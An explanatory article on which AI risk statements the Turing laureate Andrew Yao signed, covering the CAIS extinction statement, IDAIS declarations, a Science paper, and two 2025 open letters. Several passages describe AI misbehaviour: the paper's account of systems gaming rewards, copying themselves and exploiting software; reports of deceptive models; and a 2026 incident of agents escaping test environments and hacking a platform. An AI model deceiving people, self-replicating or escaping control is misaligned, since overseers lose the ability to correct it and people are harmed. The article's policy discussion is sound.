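# Andrew Yao's signatures on international AI risk statements and open letters

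## Andrew Yao's public views on AI risk and the documents that carry his name

Andrew Yao (姚期智, born 1946) is a Chinese computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a prominent public voice on the dangers of advanced AI. He signed two 2025 open letters, the Global Call for AI Red Lines and the Statement on Superintelligence. No known record shows him signing the better-known May 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit.

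Yao did not sign the 2023 text, though people sometimes assume he did. The mistake is easy to make because he has signed joint statements at scientific meetings, co-authored a paper that mentions extinction, and once told a conference in Shanghai that humans will be eliminated if they do nothing. He also advises on an international safety report.

### Why organisers want his name

Yao won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2000 for his work on the theory of computation, including cryptography and the generation of numbers that look random. The theory of computation is the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot do efficiently, a field adjacent to machine learning but separate from it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two Turing laureates whose names most often appear with his on AI risk, won their awards for work on neural networks.

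Much of the weight Yao's name adds to a statement comes from his connection to China. He was born in Shanghai, moved to the United States in 1967 and worked at several American universities before joining Tsinghua in 2004, according to Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, an interview for the business news service Yicai. He gave up his US citizenship in 2015. An appeal for worldwide cooperation on AI is less convincing without Chinese signatories, and Yao is China's only Turing laureate. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), a press release for a paper he co-wrote, puts China's first Turing winner near the top of its list of notable co-authors.

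Yao is also dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of Artificial Intelligence at Tsinghua, and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The first of these houses the Yao Class, an undergraduate programme that, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), feeds some of China's leading AI start-ups and research institutions. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, they also report that Xi Jinping has sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. They describe Yao as one of the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risks at the international level.

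Yao has been named as one of four notable figures involved in building the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA launched in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and other countries. It is a coalition of existing institutions. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its main job was to represent China in international talks, not to test models. Yao has ties to both institutions that hosted the launch. He heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and Tsinghua University described him in 2024 as chair of the academic committee at its Institute for AI International Governance.

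The document that CnAISDA shared at the launch called for scientific agreement on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that an agreement would forbid, and for early warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.) The call for red lines that Yao signed later that year was close to what the association, which he had helped to build, was already asking for. His signature does not commit the Chinese government to anything or show that it shares this view. Singer and colleagues find the association's claim to government support credible but the exact relationship unclear.

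### Signing, drafting, co-authoring and advising

A scientist's name can get onto a document about AI risk in several ways, and they commit him to very different things.

An open letter is a public text that people endorse by adding their names, usually without having written it. Signatories accept the organiser's wording as it stands, but not necessarily the organiser's other campaigns or other signatories' reasons for signing. Such letters tend to be short because every extra sentence gives somebody a reason to decline, so a signature shows little about how the person would fill in the details.

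Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) draft their own statements. Yao, Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started these meetings of Chinese and Western scientists in October 2023, and five had taken place by mid-2026. The participants' page of *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory of the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes how the scientists at the latest meeting, including Yao, drafted and signed their text over three days. Because participants have a chance to argue about the wording, these statements are better evidence of Yao's views than a letter someone else had already finished.

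Co-authors go further, because they answer for an argument and the evidence behind it. Advisers on a report commit themselves to much less, often only to having read a draft and commented on it. Yao has been both a co-author and an adviser.

### The 2024 paper in *Science*

Yao is third of the 25 authors listed on *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). They call it a "short consensus paper", which is a jointly written article whose authors share responsibility for its claims. It came out as a preprint in October 2023 and in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024, just before an AI safety summit in Seoul.

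"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" begins with the pace of AI development. Companies were racing to build general systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work, and spending on training leading models was tripling each year. The largest firms had enough cash to make their biggest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. Chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year, and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. The paper does not claim to know where this leads or when, but it asks readers to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform humans across many critical domains within the current decade or the next. Only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety at the time.

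The account of how people might lose control matters most for Yao's views. Developers train a system with a reward signal that usually fails to capture everything they want, so the system may learn to pursue the literal goal instead of its purpose. Training data also never cover every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue something undesirable in a new one. If such a system were also good at hacking, persuasion and planning, it could win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across server networks and exploit flaws in the software behind banks, media or armies. People could also lose control without any system scheming against them, if companies and militaries hand decisions over to machines because human checking is expensive and their rivals have stopped doing it.

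"Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" warns that unchecked progress could end in mass loss of life and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Yao has therefore put his name to a warning about extinction in a leading scientific journal, regardless of what he signed in 2023. Some of this was conjecture at the time, and the paper acknowledges that several of the failures it wants studied had appeared only in theory or in laboratory experiments. It also acknowledges that technical work may not solve the problems in time.

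Their proposals are more specific than an open letter could easily be:

- Major technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.
- Governments should write rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and that relax if progress slows. They should also require incident reporting, protect whistleblowers and give outside auditors deep access from the start of a model's development.
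- Developers of the most advanced systems should have to present a safety case, a structured argument, with claims that evidence could refute, that their plans keep the risks within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this.
- For exceptionally capable systems, governments must be ready to license development, restrict the systems' autonomy and halt work on them if worrying abilities appear.
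- Until the laws are in place, companies should publish "if-then" commitments: if tests find a given dangerous capability, the company takes a given safety measure.

The paper has a byline rather than a signatory list, and members of the public could not add their names, so it still should not be counted as one of Yao's signatures. Yao and his co-authors are also responsible for its growth figures, its account of lost control and its demand for a third of research budgets, whereas someone who signs a one-sentence statement is responsible only for that sentence.

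Because the paper is a consensus text by 25 people, though, a reader cannot tell which passages Yao wrote or which he would have put more mildly on his own. Tsinghua University introduced it to Chinese readers as the work of a team led by three Turing laureates, Bengio, Hinton and Yao. Oxford's press office offered journalists interviews with Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, the last two names in the byline. The two presentations are compatible, and neither shows how much of the text is Yao's.

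### Adviser to the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Bengio became its chair. All three editions list Yao as a senior adviser: the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Mindermann, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

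According to the 2026 edition, its 24 senior advisers reviewed a consolidated draft alongside government nominees, companies and civil society groups. The writers then considered the comments and used them where they thought it appropriate. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, and that the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it contains none that Yao could have endorsed.

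DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* quotes Yao calling the interim edition "a timely and authoritative account on the vital issue of AI safety". In that remark he praises the scholarship but doesn't say which of the risks he thinks most likely.

Second-hand accounts of the report can be inaccurate, so the report itself is worth checking. Singer and colleagues write that three top Chinese scientists helped to oversee it, but name only two in the next sentence, Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin. The third is presumably Yao, who is listed next to Zhang among the senior advisers.

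### What Yao himself has said

Yao made his starkest known remark on 4 July 2024 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Singer and colleagues give the longest transcription and cite the conference's recording of the opening ceremony. Yao said that people had suddenly found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and asked whether they could be sure of living with it. He then said that "if we don’t do anything, we are going to be eliminated", and that there was no question about it. He thought the destruction might come from the nature of the computer or from malicious people.

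This is stronger than anything in the *Science* paper, which presents extinction as a possibility. But Yao's statement is conditional. He was certain about what follows from doing nothing, but he gave no date and no odds that people will do nothing. A headline saying he predicts the end of humanity would leave out the condition, which contains the policy message.

His remarks a year later were calmer and more technical. In June 2025 he warned that capable models will deceive people. In July, again at the Shanghai conference, he told Jin that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, was arriving faster than expected. He said safety mattered all the more because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. GMT8 Press' *Yao Qizhi* (2025), a translated news item, reports much the same remarks, dates them to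 26 July and adds that he regards AI safety governance as a long-term project.

The point about guarantees comes from Yao's own field. A theorist can often prove that an algorithm gives a correct answer for every possible input. A cryptographer can often prove that breaking a code would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe to be intractable. Nobody has a comparable proof that a large AI model will behave safely in situations its developers never tested, so developers have to rely on tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought to try. The claim that such guarantees are missing is more modest than the one about elimination, and easier to defend.

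Yao was also more careful in July 2025 to make clear whose opinion he was giving, attributing to other experts the view that AGI may become smarter than humans and hard to control. He told Jin that people everywhere can enjoy a better life as long as safety governance is done well, and he spoke in favor of Shanghai as a place to do it.

By July 2026 his public emphasis had shifted again, at least on the conference stage. In *知名院士，发出警醒* (roughly, "Noted academician sounds a warning"), the China News Weekly reporter 王 (2026) covered his conversation with the quantum cryptographer Gilles Brassard at that year's World AI Conference. The warning is about keeping up with AI. Yao said that AI in five years would be utterly different from today's, and that the key question was how people can form better teams with AI tools. He thought even universities like MIT and Tsinghua would stay at the front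 only if their staff and students adapted quickly. The article does not mention extinction, but this is weak evidence that he had stopped worrying about it. He had signed the IDAIS London statement earlier that year, and a forum on science and education invites different remarks from a meeting about catastrophe.

### Evidence that he signed

The best evidence of what Yao signed is the list of signatories published by a statement's organiser. It links his name to a particular text, usually with an affiliation that distinguishes him from other people called Andrew Yao. However, an organiser who doesn't check signatures carefully may publish a name that someone else entered. If the list is complete, the absence of Yao's name is also evidence that he did not sign.

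Organisers' announcements can confirm that a famous person signed, but a missing name is weak evidence that someone did not, because the announcements list only a few names for journalists. Press reports often draw on those announcements, so ten articles may amount to a single source. Press reports are more useful as a record of how editors presented Yao to their readers, and reporters have occasionally asked him directly.

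Yao's own words are the best guide to what he believes, but they cannot prove that he signed anything. His remark about elimination is consistent with the CAIS statement, but he made it 13 months after CAIS published the statement, and he was talking about AI rather than a letter.

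## The 2023 extinction statement and the missing record of a signature by Yao

On 30 May 2023 CAIS published a one-sentence statement, which calls for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

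According to the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, experts found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and CAIS wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many of them took those risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that the others know it. A researcher who worries about extinction but expects colleagues to laugh has a reason to keep quiet, which a long public list of worried colleagues removes. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, a New York Times article from the day of the release, that CAIS director Dan Hendrycks called the letter a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private.

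Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was kept to 22 words so that it could unite people who disagreed about the specific risks or about what to do. He thought a list of 30 proposed interventions would have diluted the message. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had called for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 people signed that letter, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. Hinton did not sign it. Bove (2023) quotes him in Fortune as saying that if people in America stopped working on AI, people in China wouldn't. The CAIS sentence avoids this objection because it doesn't ask anyone to stop, so scientists in both countries could sign it without giving anything up.

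But the statement also commits its signatories to very little, because it contains no probability, date or policy. Bove reports that some critics thought talk of extinction was counterproductive while misinformation and bias were already doing damage, and that others suspected chief executives of using it as a distraction. The Center for AI Safety replied in its newsletter a week later that extinction was one risk among several, and that some remedies, such as making developers legally liable for harm, would help with more than one risk.

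### How CAIS checked signatures

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) verified signatories by email or through personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). People who signed online had to give their name, title, affiliation and work email address, then confirm a message CAIS sent to that address. CAIS warned that there might be a short delay before their names appeared.

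These checks make it hard for a prankster to add a famous name. They do less to prevent a genuine signature from being left off the list because, for example, the signatory overlooked the email. But CAIS would have had strong reason to follow up with someone as well known as Yao.

### Looking for Yao on the list

The earliest surviving copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* dates from 31 May 2023, the day after release. It lists about 376 names, and Yao's is not among them. The list ends in a "Show More" button, but it probably hid few or no further names, because TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, reported a total of more than 370 that same day.

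TechNode also identified three Chinese experts among the signatories: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhan was an assistant professor at Yao's own university, so TechNode would hardly have left out Yao if he had signed. However, its count was not exhaustive, as the archived list also includes Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. TechNode's report also isn't independent evidence, since it gives CAIS as its source.

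The press release is stronger evidence, because in it CAIS counted three Turing Award winners among the signatories: Hinton, Bengio and Martin Hellman, a pioneer of cryptography. Yao would have been the fourth. CAIS also mentioned "AI professors from Chinese universities" without naming any, which would have been an odd way to refer to Yao if he had signed.

Yao could still have signed later, as many people did. But his name does not appear in a 2024 printout of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which lists about 190 names, or in a copy stored on 4 October 2024, which lists about 690. It is also not among the 50 names that the page displayed in January 2026.

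All three of these later copies do include Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award in 2007 and was not on the list the day after release. Andrew Barto, who had signed by the day of release, has since won the award, so at least five signatories are now laureates. The statement also continued to gain signatories from China, including Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, Hongwei Qin of the AI company SenseTime and Hengjin Cai of Wuhan University.

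Both copies from 2024 end in the same "Show More" button, and no complete list has come to light, so Yao's name could be further down. The way CAIS orders the names makes this unlikely. It moves prominent latecomers towards the top rather than listing people alphabetically or by the date they signed. Bill Gates and the American congressman Ted Lieu are missing from the copy of 31 May 2023 but appear among the first eight names on the later ones. Sifakis is in the first 50, and Zhan, the assistant professor from Tsinghua, is 16th.

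The end of the list supports the same conclusion. The visible list grew by roughly 300 names between May 2023 and October 2024, but the person in last place on the May 2023 copy has only seven people below her on the later one, so CAIS placed nearly all the newcomers higher up. If Yao's name were hidden behind the button, CAIS would have to have ranked a Turing laureate below some 690 other people.

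Yao very probably did not sign the CAIS statement. Singer and colleagues profile both Zeng and Yao, and they report that Zeng signed it but not that Yao did. Neither CAIS nor Yao is known to have commented publicly on whether he signed. A British peer who was on the list in May 2023 is not among the names visible in October 2024, so CAIS must have moved or removed at least one signatory. It could have done the same to Yao between two copies of the list, but nothing suggests that it did.

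Yao's absence from the signatories is poor evidence that he disagreed with the statement. Roose reports that CAIS first showed it to a few high-profile AI experts, and that it then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed. Yao, a theorist at a Chinese university, may not have been asked. The Turing laureate whose absence Roose noted was Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared the award with Hinton and Bengio.

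### Chinese coverage in 2023

Readers of Chinese had little reason to connect Yao with the statement when it came out. Two reports in Chinese focused on famous people in the West who had become frightened of the technology they were building. Fortune China published a translation of Bove's article on 3 June 2023, with a photograph of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and a caption about his warning of extinction. The article introduces Hinton and Bengio as two godfathers of AI and mentions Elon Musk in connection with the March letter. It names no Chinese signatory. A post on a Chinese website for programmers led with Altman as the "father of ChatGPT" and also mentioned Hinton, Bengio and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

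The Chinese signatories got more attention in English. Besides TechNode's report, the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, published an opinion piece by Zeng on 4 June. In his own version of the piece, *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, Zeng (2023) argues that countries should jointly guard global safety while sharing the benefits of AI, so that its development stays "steady and healthy". Yao does not appear in any of this coverage, though it is a small sample.

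### The statement he signed that autumn

Five months later, Yao did sign a warning about AI. He took part in the first IDAIS meeting, held at Ditchley Park near Oxford from 18 to 20 October 2023, and signed its statement. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) has the full text in English and Chinese and lists Yao third among 19 signatories. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) put him second in its Chinese-language list, after Bengio.

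The two texts share a worry but not much else:

| | CAIS statement, May 2023 | IDAIS-Oxford statement, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Extinction | "Existential risk to humanity" |
| Timing | None given | The coming decades |
| Causes | None given | Misuse, loss of human control, and disruption of institutions even by AI that does what its designers intend |
| Proposals | Make the risk a global priority | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, red lines backed by immediate shutdown, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
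| Yao's signature | No record | On the published list |

The word "extinction" does not appear in the English text of the Oxford statement. Existential risk is broader than extinction because it also includes disasters that people survive. But on policy, Yao committed himself to far more at Oxford than he would have by signing the CAIS sentence. He endorsed binding rules for companies, including a duty to convince regulators, during training and before deployment, that their most advanced models will not cross the red lines.

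People probably think Yao signed the CAIS statement because of the Oxford one, though this is conjecture. The Financial Times covered the Oxford statement just before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It highlighted Yao as one of China's most prominent computer scientists and reported a warning that advanced AI "will pose" an existential risk in the coming decades. A reader who only partly remembered that story a year later could easily confuse the Oxford statement with the CAIS one, which was more famous and came out the same year.

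The newspaper's wording was also firmer than the English text, in which the signatories believe that AI "may pose" such a risk, but it matches the Chinese version, which uses 将 ("will"). The two versions Yao signed therefore differ on how certain the danger is, and there is no published record of which he preferred.

The overlap between the signatories must have added to the confusion. Nine of the 19 people who signed at Oxford had already signed the CAIS statement. Of the four scientists who convened the meeting, only Yao is not on the CAIS list.

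Translation may also have played a part. Fortune China translated Bove's "existential risks" as 灭绝风险, "extinction risk", whereas the Chinese text of the Oxford statement uses 生存性风险, which is closer to "risk to survival". Somebody who had learned about the debate from articles like Fortune China's might well summarise the Oxford statement as a warning of extinction, and could then easily confuse it with the 2023 extinction statement.

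## The two 2025 open letters that Yao signed

Two years after the Oxford statement, Yao signed two open letters, and the organisers of both name him as a signatory. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published on 22 September 2025, asks governments to agree on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for. The Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, asks for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

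### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Three organisations ran the first letter: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris nonprofit; The Future Society, a nonprofit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre, had started the IDAIS meetings with Yao and others, so he may have passed on the request to sign, though this is a guess.

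Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the letter at the United Nations during a meeting for its 80th anniversary. The press release from Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), names Yao next to Bengio among the "AI pioneers and Turing Award winners" who signed. The signatory list on the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, identifies him as Andrew Chi-Chih Yao of Tsinghua University.

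Only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" may sign. The organisers review each submission before they publish it and send a confirmation email, which keeps the numbers small. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed at the launch, and the totals later rose to more than 300 people and 90 organisations. The later count is undated, but the same page describes a UN meeting in July 2026 as upcoming, so the count is probably from the first half of that year.

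Yao had more fellow signatories from China on this list than he would have had on the CAIS one. They included Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, as well as two organisations, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the AI company Z.ai.

The four-paragraph letter warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen many dangers, including engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations, but it does not list extinction among them. The signatories add that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively while people give them more freedom to act. They urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", so that every provider of advanced AI has to respect the same limits.

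### Why the letter leaves the lines open

The letter doesn't specify what the red lines should be. The organisers explain in an FAQ on their website that the campaign does not endorse any particular ones, and that scientists and diplomats will have to define them together. They see red lines as the few outcomes that even rival states want to prevent. A fixed list would probably also have put off some signatories, since some of the organisers' own suggestions concern surveillance and weapons.

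Those suggestions cover both how people use AI and what the systems themselves do. Among the uses they would forbid are:

- giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- AI that passes itself off as human
- AI that makes sexual abuse material or manipulates minors
- superhuman persuasion aimed at large populations

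The suggested limits on the systems themselves would rule out:

- the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure
- AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction
- AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human permission
- AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it

Some of these lines would be much easier to agree on than others. The United States and China have already accepted that humans should control nuclear weapons. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. Lines against superhuman persuasion and self-copying would both require tests: one of persuasiveness that governments trust, and one that detects the ability to self-copy before a system uses it.

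The organisers warn that their answers may not reflect every signatory's views, so Yao's signature does not show that he backs all these examples. However, he had already endorsed one of them by signing the 2024 IDAIS-Beijing statement, which calls for limits on AI that can replicate or evolve without human oversight. The organisers cite this call as a precedent.

For enforcement, they propose a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance. At a Security Council meeting the month of the launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios objected to this approach, saying that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise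 and Perils of AI*.

The organisers answer that states negotiated treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War despite deep distrust, and that smaller countries secured a ban on landmines without the largest military powers. The landmine comparison is weaker. A country that gives up its own mines makes its territory safer whatever others do, but an AI agreement without the United States or China would leave out the home governments of most leading developers.

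### Where the effort stands as the deadline arrives

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that Yao and the others asked for. The organisers' timetable was more modest than their letter. By the end of 2026, they hoped for either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers launching them. Even if the organisers had met this timetable, the lines would probably not have been in force by the date in the letter.

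The organisers report that they held six workshops in five countries in six months and dealt with diplomats from more than twenty countries. The same six dangers came up each time: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. They take this as a sign that countries could agree on red lines, though people who attend workshops on the subject are likely to favour such limits.

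They also hoped that countries in the Hiroshima process, a set of G7 commitments on AI, would take up the idea. But according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the G7 leaders did not mention that process in the texts they adopted in June 2026.

The subject did become more urgent that July, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the incident was a persistent concern at the UN's meetings in September, when the Security Council held its first session specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

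Some officials moved towards the letter's position. On 7 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments to agree on red lines and set up independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Two weeks later 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They want mandatory testing before release and want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and bring states together when AI crosses "capability thresholds". Unlike a red line, such a threshold would lead to a meeting and would not prohibit anything.

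Neither the American nor the Chinese leader was among the 22. Donald Trump told the General Assembly that week that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Red Lines organisers list his vice-president, JD Vance, among politicians who have supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with that speech. The United States and China did make a narrow deal on AI incidents.

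On 9 November nine governments and nine AI companies signed a declaration in Paris. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they promise common evaluation methods, better incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training. This is close to the last of the suggested lines, but the declaration does not forbid building a system that cannot be shut down. CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that it contains no shared limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

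Two of the three organisers were by then asking for less. On 24 September CeSIA and The Future Society joined another group in publishing AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which asks governments to *open* negotiations on international thresholds. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which then builds better AI again. Four days later, Yao was not among the statement's nine individual signatories. The UN's schedule now runs past the deadline too. In November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He told the Security Council that the framework should include independent oversight and common baselines for the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief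 calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter of March 2023, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* a month after the Red Lines letter. In a single sentence, the statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in".

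According to the preamble, leading companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, and this has raised fears ranging from the loss of people's economic role and freedoms to "potential human extinction". As with the CAIS statement, the organisers wanted to create common knowledge, this time of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

Anyone could sign the statement, so its signature count grew much faster than that of the Red Lines letter. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000 signatures on the day of the launch, and FLI counted more than 15,000 by that evening. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000. FLI's next monthly newsletter gave a total of about 65,000, and a later, undated copy of the statement's page listed 71,390,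 including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The organiser's page that names Yao is that Future of Life Institute newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, which includes him with Bengio, Russell and Hinton among the scientists and AI experts who signed. An announcement like this is slightly weaker evidence than a signatory list, but no other Andrew Yao would be named alongside those researchers.

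The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, so a company could not build such a system in secret, even if it never sold it. Ordinary AI tools would remain legal. Both conditions must be met before the prohibition can be lifted. It would stay in place if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public refused it, or if the public wanted it but scientists objected. The statement does not make the two conditions sufficient, so governments could keep the prohibition even after both were met.

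The first condition is also demanding. Scientists would have to agree that people *will* develop superintelligence safely, so a method that works in principle would not be enough if scientists expected companies to cut corners.

The statement doesn't specify which scientists count or how many may dissent before a consensus stops being broad. It also doesn't specify whether public support means a poll, a vote in parliament or a referendum, whether the public of one country can decide for everyone else, or who would enforce the prohibition. FLI released an American poll with the statement, in which 64 percent of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but a poll of Americans can't show public support in other countries.

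The meaning of "superintelligence" is also somewhat unclear. The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement uses "essentially all". (The release dates from the launch, although its web page now carries a date in March 2026.) A system could meet the first definition years before the second, so lawmakers would have to choose which one to use.

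### Objections to the prohibition

In the press release, Russell, who signed, argued that the statement simply asks for proper safeguards, given that the people building the technology themselves see a significant chance that it will wipe out humanity. He said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." On this reading, developers would have to prove that their technology is safe, as a company must before it can sell a new medicine.

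His point answers the complaint that the signatories want to stop AI forever. But it fits the first condition better than the second, because public buy-in is not a safety measure. The comparison with medicine is also limited, since drug companies may develop a product before showing that it is safe. FLI used the word that Russell avoided. It put "Ban" in its newsletter headline, and its president at the time, Max Tegmark, said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence.

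Another complaint is that the request is too vague to act on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, arguing that creating common knowledge is important and need not involve asking for a particular policy. He reads the text as saying that, under anything like present conditions, nobody should take an action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. This is a good defence of an open letter, but a regulator would still have to judge that chance before a training run begins.

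It is also unclear how scientists could agree that superintelligence is safe if nobody may build and study it. Bengio's comment in the press release suggests that they should first work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". They could do at least some of that research on weaker systems, and the kind of mathematical proof that Yao finds lacking in AI would not require building the system first. But if no such proof exists, the prohibition could last a very long time.

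The most practical objection is that a country which stops may simply fall behind one that doesn't. The 2025 text has no answer to this. FLI came closer to one in September 2026, when Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, set out what the institute wants every country to do:

- license AI systems both before development and before release, with companies having to guarantee that they are safe and controllable
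- make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if it is significant
- halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, recursive self-improvement in particular
- shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of the national market

The last of these gives countries without leading AI companies some influence over countries that have them. Under the third, regulators could inspect how a company develops its models instead of predicting how capable the result will be. They would still need to decide how much automated research is too much. At present the companies set and judge their own limits, as AI Safety Connect noted in the September statement, which FLI also signed.

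The American government still wants to encourage AI development, which remains a difficulty for this programme. The programme is also FLI's rather than Yao's, since he signed the statement almost a year before Aguirre published these demands.

### How the letters compare with Yao's own views

| | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Governments | Nobody in particular |
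| Request | An international agreement on red lines, with enforcement | A prohibition on developing superintelligence |
| Timing | By the end of 2026 | No start date; stays at least until both conditions are met |
| Left open | Which uses and behaviours to forbid | Who judges consensus and public support, and who enforces the prohibition |
| Who could sign | People and organisations of standing | Anyone |

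The organisers published comments from some signatories alongside both letters, eight on the Red Lines website and 13 in FLI's press release, but none from Yao. His reasons for signing therefore have to be inferred from what he has said and signed elsewhere.

Yao had already supported most of what the Red Lines letter asks for. At Oxford in 2023, he endorsed red lines backed by immediate shutdown, which is more specific than anything in the 2025 text. The letter adds a deadline and a wider set of concerns, including unemployment and human rights, which he is not known for speaking about. His best-known warnings are about powerful systems that deceive people or escape their control.

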